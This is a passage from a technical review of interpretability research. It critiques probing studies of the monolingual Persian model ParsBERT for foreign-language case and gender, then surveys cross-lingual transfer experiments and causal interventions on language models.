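Definite articles make up about a fifth of the German words with a case label. If the twelve combinations of singular gender and case were equally common, the spelling of the article would remove 1.27 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about its case. Averaged over all the labelled words, this gives a score of roughly 0.1 without using any noun ending, adjective or neighbouring word. A probe should get this much even from a network with random weights, provided *der*, *den* and *dem* reach the network as different tokens.

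So either the probe could not use the spelling, or it did and the score did not show it. Pooled scoring with negative values set to zero would have hidden a modest success. Unknown tokens could have removed the spelling, although this is less likely for German, where part-of-speech scores were good. Or the probe may have had too little data. One German treebank has 10,621 labelled words, and a linear probe for four cases has 3,076 weights and constants to fit at each layer. A probe that overfits can score zero or below even when it often picks the right case.

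None of these has much to do with whether ParsBERT learned inflectional paradigms, so the zeros for German, Russian and Turkish don't show that such paradigms fail to carry over from Persian. They may well fail to, since a model can't learn from Persian that *mit* takes the dative.

### Script, vocabulary and leaked text

ParsBERT's language-identity scores correspond more closely to writing systems than to language contact. The scores are highest for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, each of which has a script that no other test language uses, and lower for English, French, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet. Basirat and colleagues attribute the high scores to lexical influence, shared ancestry and regional contact, but they do not explain the score for Japanese, and they call the low score for Turkish notable. Script explains both the Japanese and Turkish scores without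 reference to the languages' history.

Script also accounts for which languages have neurons of their own. A neuron that responds only to Cyrillic is active in one of the eight languages and gets a perfect LAPE score of 0. One that responds equally to Latin letters in four languages scores 2 bits out of a possible 3, so the method will usually discard it. Russian can therefore have selective neurons while German has none. Basirat and colleagues propose script and poor tokenization as a reason for the many Japanese neurons. This is probably the best-supported explanation in the paper, given what Verma and colleagues found about script in larger models.

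Arabic has a different advantage, because it uses nearly the same letters as Persian, and Persian has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Arabic. ParsBERT's tokenizer will keep many Arabic words whole, and the model has learned informative vectors for those words from Persian text. ParsBERT should therefore score well on Arabic whether or not contact with Arabic changed Persian grammar.

The Arabic case score is still the most interesting number in the study, because Arabic spelling shows so little about case. Most case endings are short vowels that writers leave out. In Universal Dependencies' tables, the word for "all" or "every" is spelled the same in the nominative, accusative and genitive. A probe must therefore rely more on context, such as a preceding preposition, to recover case. The score rises from 0.02 to about 0.2 through the layers, as one would expect if later layers combine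 a word with its neighbours. ParsBERT may have learned to do this from Persian. But untrained networks also mix in neighbouring words, and 69% of the Arabic case labels are genitive, many of them predictable from simple patterns.

The training data may also have included Arabic text. Basirat and colleagues call ParsBERT's training "strictly monolingual" and write that structural similarities "cannot result from direct exposure", but they report no check of this. Farahani and colleagues describe removing junk characters and standardising the Persian ones, but they don't describe identifying the language of each sentence. Their cleaning would keep an Arabic quotation in a Persian news article, since its letters look Persian. At the corpus size Basirat and colleagues give, 0.1% foreign text would be 3.9 million tokens. English text is also likely to leak into a web corpus, and English has the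 highest part-of-speech score.

### Neuron counts with two readings

Basirat and colleagues introduce neuron counts carefully. They write that a large count suggests a signal spread over many neurons and a small one suggests a signal concentrated in a few, but they warn that a small count may also mean the information is in shared neurons that the method misses. The problem is how they interpret particular counts.

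| Count | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Few neurons for nominative and accusative | Compact encoding, because Persian has subjects and objects |
| No neurons for English, French, German and Turkish | Weak information, or information in shared neurons |
| Many neurons for instrumental and dative | Weak cues spread over many neurons |
| Many neurons for Japanese | Information localised in highly selective neurons |

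A low count is interpreted as compact encoding for the nominative but as weak or shared encoding for German, while a high count is interpreted as spread-out encoding for the instrumental but as localised encoding for Japanese. Each interpretation could be right, but the counts can't be used to choose between them. The near-zero case scores in German, Russian and Turkish are also hard to reconcile with the claim that ParsBERT encodes the nominative and accusative compactly, because an encoding can't be compact if it doesn't carry the information.

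The values with the most neurons are unevenly distributed across the languages, so some of these neurons may respond to a language or a script. Neuter nouns occur only in German and Russian. The instrumental words are all Russian except for 42 in the Hindi treebank and 187 in the Turkish one. Outside Russian there are 3,807 dative words, of which 3,078 are German, 727 Turkish and 2 Hindi. Nearly all of these are in Latin letters, compared with 55% of the nominatives, 34% of the accusatives and 22% of the genitives. A neuron that responds to Latin letters will therefore be more active for these datives than for the other three cases, whether or not ParsBERT has learned anything about recipients.

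The ergative and the ablative may count against this explanation. Only Hindi has words labelled ergative, a case for certain subjects, and the words labelled ablative, a case for movement away from something, are all Turkish except for one Hindi word. If the neuron counts reflected only which language the words came from, both cases should have many neurons, particularly the ergative, since Hindi has some neurons of its own. The paper's discussion doesn't mention either case. They may have had too few words to pass the activity threshold, or their neuron counts may have been low.

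Neurons for languages are most common in layer 2 and the top layers, and neurons for case and gender peak in layers 2 and 12, so the three groups may overlap. Basirat and colleagues could check this with their existing lists. If the same neurons appear in all three, the method has probably found neurons for scripts and mislabeled them as neurons for languages, case and gender.

### Findings that hold up

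The most reliable result is that ParsBERT's vectors contain a lot of information about which language a foreign token comes from. The label is balanced across languages, so no plausible scoring rule would produce this result if the information were absent. This information probably comes from script, so the result reflects the input more than anything ParsBERT learned about those languages.

The results also show no link between a language's contact with Persian and how well probes recover its parts of speech. Turkish scores lower than French and German, although its speakers have had nearly a millennium of contact with Persian speakers. This doesn't establish that the model represents universal syntax, because probes can recover parts of speech very well even from untrained networks, as Hewitt and Liang found for English. The low scores for Japanese and Hindi may only mean that the tokenizer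 handles those scripts badly.

Some information about gender can probably be recovered in French, Hindi and Arabic, where the treebanks have gender labels and the scores are above zero. How much of it distinguishes masculine from feminine, rather than only identifying words that have gender, depends on how unlabelled words were treated, which is not explained. Any information that does distinguish masculine from feminine could come from spelling. For instance, Arabic feminine nouns and adjectives usually end in a letter that masculine ones lack.

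The selective neurons seem to be concentrated in layers 2 and 12, but their count is weak evidence of how compactly ParsBERT encodes case or gender. The high scores for case in French and Japanese, and for gender in Japanese and Turkish, cannot be used as evidence about those features. The study therefore does not establish whether ParsBERT represents anything that corresponds to German case.

### A repeat that could decide the rest

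A better version of the experiment could use the same treebanks and most of the same method. It would score each language separately, use only words that have a label, publish the entropy beside every score, and leave negative scores negative. The case test would exclude Japanese and French, and the gender test would exclude Japanese and Turkish.

Testing Basirat and colleagues' explanation requires labels for subject and object rather than case. They propose that ParsBERT learned subjects and objects from Persian, and all eight treebanks mark which word is the subject or object of which verb, including the two without case labels. The Japanese treebank has 805 nouns as subjects of verbs and 739 as objects, and the French one has 539 and 785. A probe for this distinction could be run on all eight languages and on Persian, where it is most likely to succeed. Failure on Persian would be evidence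 against the explanation even without results from the other languages.

Because the eight treebanks are translations of one another, a sentence held out in one language should be held out in all of them. The treebanks' developers recommend ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the sentences and tests on the remaining tenth, repeated until each tenth has been tested. Target words should also be held out. This is impossible for the English pronouns and German articles, so their results should be reported separately.

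Each probe would then run on four models of the same design:

- ParsBERT as it is, with its unknown-token rate and tokens per word given for each language and each case.
- Several untrained controls with random weights and random token vectors.
- A new Persian model trained on text from which foreign sentences, including Arabic ones, have been removed, and an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text. Both would use a tokenizer that covers all the test scripts.
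- A model trained on the test language, such as German, as the upper reference point.

The repeat would replace the neuron counts with curves that plot information against the number of neurons, drawn separately for each language. Separate curves would avoid confusing the neuter with Russian, or the dative with Latin letters. The repeat would also include the same curves for the untrained controls.

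A probe could recover German case for several reasons, and the test on prepositions would help distinguish them. The probe would be trained only on the objects of verbs, with the articles hidden, and then classify nouns after *mit* and *ohne*.

| Result for German case | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The Persian models do no better than the untrained controls | Spelling and network design account for the score |
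| The unfiltered Persian model does better, the filtered one doesn't | German in the training text |
| Both Persian models do better on new objects of verbs, but not after *mit* and *ohne* | Roles learned from Persian |
| Both do better on new objects of verbs and after *mit* and *ohne* | Foreign text that the filter missed, or a general skill at using neighbouring words |

Basirat and colleagues' explanation predicts the third result, with a smaller advantage for the Persian models in German than in French or English, where they would be tested on subjects and objects. Their published scores are compatible with all four results.

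## Transfer between languages

Basirat and colleagues probed ParsBERT without training it on any German. Other researchers have studied how grammar carries over between languages. Some check whether a multilingual model uses the same neurons for gender in Arabic as in Italian. Others take a model trained on one language, train it on another, and measure how much the earlier training helps.

Multilingual BERT was trained on many languages that mark gender, so even if it uses one encoding of gender for all of them, we couldn't infer whether a model could develop that encoding from a language without gender. Teaching a monolingual model a new language is a closer test. But the new text marks the grammatical feature being tested, so the model's final score reflects both what it already represented and what it learned from that text.

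### Neurons that languages share

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, compared 43 languages in three multilingual models: multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa. They covered 14 grammatical categories, including case, gender and number. For each language and category, they used a linear probe, trained on random subsets of neurons (elements of the hidden vector), to search the last layer for the 50 neurons that best predicted the category. They then counted how many of those 50 each pair of languages shared.

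On average, two languages shared about ten of the 50 neurons, while two random sets of 50 from multilingual BERT's 768 neurons would share about three. The table gives the percentage of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa, base | XLM-RoBERTa, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
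| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |

Closely related languages shared more neurons, and so did languages with more training text. Categories with many possible values, such as case, usually had less overlap. Stańczak and colleagues also conclude that larger models share fewer neurons, perhaps because a small model has to reuse its neurons. The results for number and part of speech seem to contradict this, but the same overlap passes the test more easily in the large model, because its hidden vectors are longer and random sets of neurons overlap less.

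Two languages could use exactly the same neurons even if the sets of 50 found for each share only ten. Multilingual BERT encodes grammar redundantly, so many sets work about equally well. Suppose French and Spanish both use the same 250 neurons for gender, all equally informative, and the search picks 50 of them at random for each language. The two sets would then share ten neurons on average.

Each comparison is between two languages that mark the category, so Turkish, which has no gender, can't appear in the gender comparisons. The overlap is evidence that multilingual models reuse neurons across languages that mark a feature, but it isn't evidence about languages that lack the feature.

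### A gender probe tested on another language

A more direct test is to train a probe on one language and apply it unchanged to another. Schröter and Basirat did this with their gender probes for multilingual BERT. Transfer worked best between languages with the same genders. The Arabic probe did best on Italian, which also has masculine and feminine, and moderately well on languages that add a neuter. Danish, which has common and neuter gender instead, transferred worst. Scores were highest in layers 9 to 11, which Schröter and Basirat take as a sign that the transferable part of gender is mostly semantic.

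The Arabic probe also did fairly well on Beja, which multilingual BERT never saw in training. A probe that ignored the hidden vectors and guessed from Arabic gender frequencies would score slightly below zero on Beja, so the positive score has to come from the vectors. But the test used only about 56 Beja nouns, a tenth of the 555 in the data. Beja is also related to Arabic and has borrowed words from it, so the model may have recognised some of the nouns.

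Multilingual BERT was trained on many other languages with grammatical gender, so the Beja result suggests only that a model can extend an existing encoding of gender to a new language. It isn't evidence that a model can develop such an encoding without training on gendered text.

The Italian probe recovered more information about German gender than the German probe did, which is hard to believe because Italian has no neuter and German does. The scoring may explain this result. Schröter and Basirat weighted the loss by the gender frequencies of the language on which they trained the probe. If this gave neuter nouns a weight of zero, the loss would cover only masculine and feminine nouns, while the baseline of 1.54 bits would still include all three genders. A probe that always gave masculine and feminine equal probability would then have a loss of 1 bit per noun and appear to have gained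 0.54 bits. Scores for transfer from languages with two genders to languages with three may therefore be too high. Transfer among Arabic, Italian and Beja doesn't have this problem because all three have the same two genders.

Other categories vary in how well they transfer. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) trained probes on multilingual BERT in languages such as Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish and tested them on six others. The probes identified nouns well in the new languages, but not adjectives. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reports that the direction separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in next-token models generalises across languages "to some degree".

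Probes for subject and object also transfer well. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes on multilingual BERT to distinguish subjects from objects in 24 languages. On languages other than the one they were trained on, the probes were right 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers trained the probes only on verbs with an object, then tested them on subjects of verbs without one, as in "the man slept". Basque gives such subjects the same case as objects, and Hindi and Urdu do so in some constructions. Probes trained on these three languages were more likely than the rest to classify such subjects as objects, even in other languages. The case system of a probe's training language therefore affects how it classifies nouns in other languages. A similar test on a Persian model would show whether it separates subjects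 from objects the same way in Persian and German.

### Sparse features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse features shared across languages in two next-token models with 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text. For each language and grammatical feature, they trained a probe on the sum of a sentence's token vectors. They then estimated how much each sparse feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 with the largest effects.

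For some grammatical features, the sets of most influential sparse features in different languages overlapped by as much as 50%, measured as the number of sparse features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 32 with this overlap share about 21. One sparse feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

Brinkmann and colleagues removed sparse features from Llama-3-8B to test whether the probes depended on features shared between languages. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, so the probes rely mostly on a small group of features.

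A sparse feature that helps predict a grammatical feature in many languages doesn't necessarily represent that grammatical feature alone. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their multilingual sparse features, compared with an average of 13.9% for such pairs. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages express gender and number in the same ending or pronoun. A sparse feature that helps predict gender in 15 languages might therefore respond to singular pronouns that refer to people.

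Testing languages without grammatical gender would be a useful check. If the sparse feature shared by all 15 languages also responds to Turkish words for men or women, it probably represents sex rather than grammatical gender. The same test could help explain what a Persian model represents. Llama-3-8B is not evidence about monolingual models, however, because its training text was mostly English but included many other languages.

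### English past tense and Chinese

*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied the past tense, which changes the form of English verbs, as in *walk* and *walked*, but not of Chinese verbs. The researchers gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that handles both languages well, prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be *walked*. In the Chinese version, the model only has to repeat the verb.

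The researchers looked for the parts of the model that matter for each language, including attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads in layer 21 promoted the correct verb in both languages. When they switched these heads off, the correct verb fell in the model's ranking of possible next words, by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.

Two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense forms and were mainly active in English. Without them, English present-tense forms rose by an average of 83 places in the model's ranking, but the Chinese results hardly changed. The last few feed-forward layers also mattered only for English. With these layers switched off, the model ranked the correct form first for 11 of 62 English verbs, down from 36. In Chinese, the number fell from 16 to 15, but this comparison is less secure because the model was already failing on most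 of the Chinese verbs.

The model thus has components for marking tense that it uses in English and largely doesn't need in Chinese. A model trained only on Chinese would gain little from learning English past-tense forms. It might still represent past time, which Chinese expresses with words such as "yesterday". Even with Chinese input, the two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense words, including Chinese verbs followed by *le*, which often marks a completed action. Qwen has also learned English, so testing whether this behavior depends on English training would require a Chinese-only model.

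Zhang and colleagues compared separately trained models on another task. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The English model GPT-2 and a Chinese model of the same design solved the task with similar sets of attention heads. In both models, some heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and others copy the remaining name.

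This is good evidence that models trained on different languages can develop similar mechanisms without sharing any training. But a model can solve the task, called "indirect object identification", without representing indirect objects. It only needs to detect which name occurs twice and output the other. Tracking repeated words helps predict both English and Chinese text, so the similarity is better evidence for a general skill than for shared grammar.

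### New word vectors for a frozen network

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a BERT-type model on English, then froze its layers and learned new token vectors from text in another language. Layers trained only on English therefore had to process the new language. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best version averaged 70.0% over 15 languages, compared with 71.1% for models trained on English and the test language together.

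To test grammar, the researchers transferred models in the opposite direction, from other languages to English. They trained models on ten other languages, froze the layers, and learned token vectors from 3 million English sentences. They then masked the verb in an English sentence and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the form that agreed with the subject. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The column for simple sentences covers cases like "the author laughs", and the column for prepositional phrases covers cases like "the author near the guards laughs".

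| Language of the frozen layers | All agreement tests | Simple sentences | Across a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, with its original vectors | 86.5% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| English, with new vectors | 58.2% | 76.2% | 56.9% |
| Russian | 73.6% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Spanish | 65.7% | 93.8% | 52.8% |
| Vietnamese | 62.1% | 81.2% | 57.9% |
| Chinese | 61.1% | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| German | 57.6% | 56.2% | 53.4% |

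Chinese and Vietnamese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so these two rows come close to testing the question. Both models did better overall than the German one, although German has agreement. The Chinese and Vietnamese models averaged 61.6%, compared with 63.5% for the eight other languages apart from English, or 62.0% if Russian is also excluded. Whether the first language had agreement therefore made almost no difference, except perhaps for Russian.

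The Chinese model could have achieved its scores without already representing agreement. English token vectors can include the fact that *dogs* and *are* are plural, and the frozen layers then only have to combine information from neighbouring words, which a model can learn to do from Chinese text. The scores fit this explanation, since the Chinese and Vietnamese models did much better on simple sentences than on those where a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb.

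The English model with new token vectors is the most informative control. Its layers had learned English agreement, but its score fell from 86.5% to 58.2% with newly trained English vectors. The method therefore loses much of the ability even when the frozen layers have it, so a low score for another language doesn't show that its layers lacked anything useful. The agreement tests also include no frozen network with random weights, so we can't tell how much of the Chinese model's 61.1% came from training on Chinese and how much from the new English vectors.

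Artetxe and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions about grammar than about meaning. Models from other languages did about as well as the English one on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but the gaps were larger on the grammar tests.

### Learning a task in another language

de Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2021), in *On the ability of monolingual models to learn language-agnostic representations*, didn't replace the token vectors at all. They took BERT-type models trained on English, German, Portuguese or Vietnamese and fine-tuned them on labelled tasks in each of the four languages. They also trained a model from random weights on each task. The table gives question-answering scores on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct answer.

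| First language | English questions | German questions | Portuguese questions | Vietnamese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | 21.5 | 13.4 | 27.2 | 13.9 |
| English | 88.3 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| German | 78.3 | 68.6 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| Vietnamese | 76.0 | 29.6 | 40.0 | 79.5 |

On English questions, the three foreign models scored within about three points of one another and more than 50 points above the model with random weights. de Souza and colleagues conclude that models perform similarly whatever their first language. Their conclusion holds for English and Portuguese questions but less well for German and Vietnamese ones, where the foreign models' scores differ by up to 20 points. Training on German did not always help. On a test of logical inference in Vietnamese, the German model got 48.0% right, while the model with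 random weights got 54.1%.

The experiment doesn't isolate a grammatical feature. Vietnamese has no grammatical gender, but a model can find the answer to most German questions without knowing whether a noun is masculine or neuter. The researchers found 14,928 Vietnamese sentences in the Portuguese corpus, the one case of contamination they measured. English is more likely to leak into other corpora, which may be one reason all three foreign models did so well on English questions.

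### Four first languages and English grammar

Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, measured grammar directly. They trained small masked language models on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese, then continued training on English sentences paired with translations in the first language. For comparison, they gave other models only the bilingual training. They tested both groups on the minimal pairs in BLiMP, which cover 12 areas of English grammar.

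The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from training on the first language. Determiner–noun agreement items use pairs such as "these dogs" and "this dogs". Filler–gap items include sentences such as "I know what she bought", where "what" is the object of the later verb "bought".

| First language | Overall | Subject–verb agreement | Determiner–noun agreement | Filler–gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
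| French | 5.3 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| German | 5.2 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Russian | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Gains in subject–verb agreement were small for both Japanese, which lacks it, and Russian, which has it, so the Japanese result is weak evidence that a model needs earlier training on a language with agreement. On determiner–noun agreement, Japanese helped slightly more than Russian, even though Russian words for "this" change in the plural and Japanese ones don't. French and German share an alphabet and many words with English, which could explain their advantage at least as well as shared grammar.

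The filler–gap result may be the best evidence that one particular property of a language affects transfer. Oba and colleagues note that Japanese is the only one of the four languages in which the gap comes before the filler, and Japanese helped least. But with 12 areas of grammar and four languages, some results will match a known difference between languages by chance, and Japanese gave only small gains in most areas, not just this one. Oba and colleagues say the link needs more research.

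All the models were weak, with overall scores between 52.8% and 61.1% after both stages. The comparison models had also seen some of the first language in the translations, so the gains measure the effect of training on more French or Japanese, rather than on any at all. The results still show that training on one language can help a small model learn the grammar of another, but not that the model already represented the English distinctions.

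If a model already had a useful encoding of agreement, its advantage should be largest early in its English training, before other models catch up. Oba and colleagues found that accuracy mostly improved only after dozens of passes through the English text, and that the models' scores on subject–verb agreement moved further apart towards the end. This timing suggests that the models differed more in how well they could learn from English than in whether they started with a usable encoding of agreement.

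### Case endings added to English

Natural languages differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate one grammatical feature. Russian differs from English in script, vocabulary, word order and case, and a Russian corpus also covers different topics. In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) avoided this problem by modifying English. Their program took a corpus in which linguists had marked every subject and object, then changed the word order or added case endings and left the rest of the text almost unchanged.

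In one version of English, a singular subject ends in *-kar* ("the broker" becomes "the brokerkar"), a plural subject in *-kon*, a singular object in *-kin* and a plural object in *-ker*. The researchers removed one verb from each sentence and trained recurrent networks, an older type than BERT, to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. They trained a separate set of networks from scratch for each version.

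With ordinary English word order and no case endings, the networks were right about 95.7% of subjects and 90.0% of objects. With unambiguous case endings, accuracy was above 98% for both in all three word orders tested. The endings helped most when the order of subject, verb and object varied at random from sentence to sentence:

| Endings on subjects and objects | Subject number | Object number |
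|---|---|---|
| No added endings | 88.6% | 74.1% |
| Endings for number only | 96.0% | 86.1% |
| Endings for number and case | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Even the number endings let the network distinguish subjects and objects from other nouns, because other nouns didn't have them. These endings account for about 70% of the improvement for subjects and half for objects. The rest came from distinguishing subjects from objects.

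These networks had not learned any earlier language, so case endings made the task easier for them without any transfer. German case endings could help a model trained on Persian in the same way. If that model quickly learned to identify German subjects and objects, this might be because German marks many of them clearly, not because the model already encoded case.

Researchers could also use the method of Ravfogel and colleagues to change the first language. They could train one model on ordinary Persian and another on the same text with artificial case endings, then teach both German. The two Persian texts would share script, vocabulary and topic, and differ in one grammatical feature. Dango and its unfiltered twin are a similar pair, but they differ in their exposure to English rather than in the grammar of their first language.

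### Faster learning and prior encoding

A model that already represents case should learn German case faster than a model with random weights. But faster learning doesn't show that a model already represented case, because a model can learn faster for many other reasons. Training on Persian teaches it to combine neighbouring words, keep track of repeated words, and use context from earlier in the sentence, all of which would help with almost any language. These skills may even come from data that isn't language. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020), which Oba and colleagues cite, found that training on music improved a model's later performance on text, even though music has no nouns and so can't have taught the model case.

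As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a Persian model has an encoding that corresponds to German case. If it does, there is a 95% chance that it will learn German case faster than a random network. If it doesn't, the chance is still 90% because of its general skills. Observing faster learning should then raise our estimate from 30% to only 31%.

An advantage in learning case, but not other parts of German, would be more informative evidence. The next table uses invented numbers for the experiment with artificial case endings to show how many million words of German each model needs to reach 80% accuracy on case and on verb position.

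| Model before learning German | German case | German verb position |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary Persian | 20 | 20 |
| Persian with case endings | 10 | 20 |

Here, training on ordinary Persian halves the amount of German the model needs for both tasks, as expected if it learned a general skill. The case endings halve it again, but only for case, so the model has learned something more specific from them. If the model trained on ordinary Persian also needed only 10 million words for case but 20 million for verb position, researchers might suspect that ordinary Persian had already taught it something useful for case. That could still be a general skill that matters more for case than for verb position, so they would need to compare several parts of German grammar.

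Researchers would also need to test the model before it sees any German. They could use a probe to check whether the model separates subjects from objects in Persian, and the learning curve to check whether its advantage in German case begins early. An advantage that appears only after millions of German words is easier to explain by better learning than by a prior encoding. An advantage that appears at once could also come from German text in the Persian corpus, so that corpus would have to be free of German.

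None of the experiments on teaching a new language meets these conditions. Those by Artetxe and colleagues and Oba and colleagues include first languages without agreement, but the first languages also differ in many other ways. The results are good evidence that training on one language helps a model learn another, but weak evidence that the model already represented a grammatical feature its first language lacks.

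## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. ParsBERT might give *dem* and *den* different hidden vectors only because they are different tokens, and the difference might not affect how its later layers predict a word. Researchers test whether a model uses some information through an intervention, in which they change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output.

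*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the sparse features that a probe of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses to separate true from false statements with those that influence the model's own answers. It ranked the features by their importance to each, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

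A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than the grammatical feature. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, rewrote Spanish sentences to change the gender of one noun and of the words that agree with it. For example, *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer", masculine) became *la programadora talentosa*. Probes on whole-sentence vectors predicted gender with over 90% accuracy in the original text, but only about 60% once the data included the rewritten sentences. The probes had apparently relied on other differences between sentences about men and sentences about women. Some of the drop may be due to errors in the rewriting, since a native speaker accepted only 76% of the rewritten sentences in a sample.

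This method works only for nouns that refer to people or animals. Spanish *puente* ("bridge") is always masculine, so a researcher can't change its gender without replacing the word. For nouns that do refer to people or animals, grammatical gender usually changes together with sex, and a Persian model may well represent sex. Case is easier to test because the same German noun can be nominative in one sentence and accusative in another.

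### Removing units

The simplest intervention is to set some units to zero and measure how much worse the model gets. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) did this in seven next-token models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The units were elements of the hidden vectors. For each of the 67 types of minimal pair in BLiMP, the researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They chose the units using half the pairs and tested the model on the other half.

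Without these units, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 without a random 1% of units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek. The DeepSeek result is little evidence that the selected units matter in that model, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant, since other units may carry the same information.

Subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement and the agreement of words like *herself* shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another, and only 6% to 8% with other areas of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models. But they also selected units using sentences in which a noun or verb had been replaced to change the meaning without breaking any grammatical rule, and these units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Some of the shared units may therefore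 respond to unexpected words in general, including verbs with the wrong ending.

In Gemma, each set of selected units contains about 870 units. The sets for agreement in Russian and English shared 10% of their units (roughly 87), while those for Chinese and English shared 2.2% (roughly 19). Two random sets would share 1% (roughly 9). The Chinese tests covered classifiers and pronouns because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects. In a further comparison of 57 languages, languages with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

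Selecting units this way requires an ungrammatical sentence for each grammatical one. Persian has no grammatical gender, so a gender error cannot make a Persian sentence ungrammatical.

### Swapping activity between sentences

Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never has in ordinary text. A more natural intervention copies the unit's value from another sentence. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) used prompts such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it". They divided the probability of the wrong verb, *observe*, by that of the right one, *observes*. They then gave one neuron the value it has when the prompt begins "The doctors" and measured the change in this ratio. If the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the neuron's effect is 0.5/0.25 − 1, or 1.

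They treated each element of the hidden vectors as a neuron, which gives 9,984 neurons in each BERT-type model. They ranked the neurons by effect and swapped more and more of them together. The table gives the share of neurons swapped when the combined effect was largest, for sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject. XGLM is a multilingual next-token model.

| Language | Monolingual model | Multilingual BERT | XGLM |
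|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| French | 10.6% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| German | 8.7% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 5.8% | 2.9% | 37.5% |
| Finnish | 4.8% | not reported | not reported |

Multilingual BERT needed more neurons than the monolingual model in two languages and fewer in the other two, so training on a single language didn't consistently make the encoding more compact. Mueller and colleagues added 96 neurons at a time, so the difference between 5.8% and 8.7% is only three steps. All five languages mark subject–verb agreement, so the result may not hold for a feature that the training language lacks.

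The most influential neurons for different English constructions overlapped in multilingual BERT, but hardly at all in a control copy with random weights. In another control, the neurons for these constructions had almost no overlap with those that mattered for common word pairs such as "police officer".

In multilingual BERT, swapping every neuron had almost no effect on the ratio, but swapping the best subset had an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues explain that many other neurons weakly favour the wrong verb and cancel the effect. They conclude that tests of a model's output can underestimate how sensitive it is to grammar. Their measure may exaggerate this difference, though, because the effect is 340 if the ratio rises from 0.001 to 0.341, and the original verb is then still almost three times as likely as the other.

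### Adding or deleting a direction

When many neurons together encode a grammatical feature, researchers can change them all at once by moving the hidden vector in one direction. Amini and colleagues took masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences, subtracted the feminine vectors from the masculine ones, and averaged the differences. They then masked a word in a sentence, added or subtracted this average, and compared the model's predictions with those for the version in the other gender.

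In XLM-RoBERTa, the shift removed 86% of the difference between the two sets of predictions for articles and other determiners, and 61% for adjectives. A shift along a simpler direction, from the average vector of all feminine examples to that of all masculine ones, removed nearly as much. The model's predictions therefore depend on a direction that researchers can estimate from labelled text. But the researchers shifted the vectors from which the model predicts the masked word, so the test provides little evidence about how earlier layers determine gender.

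If deleting a direction has no effect, the model may still use the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models that process images and text, in which probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Intervening on one direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B, but removing even 16 directions had no selective effect in BAGEL, apparently because the information was mixed with activity the model needs for other things.

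### Plural as a mark and singular as its absence

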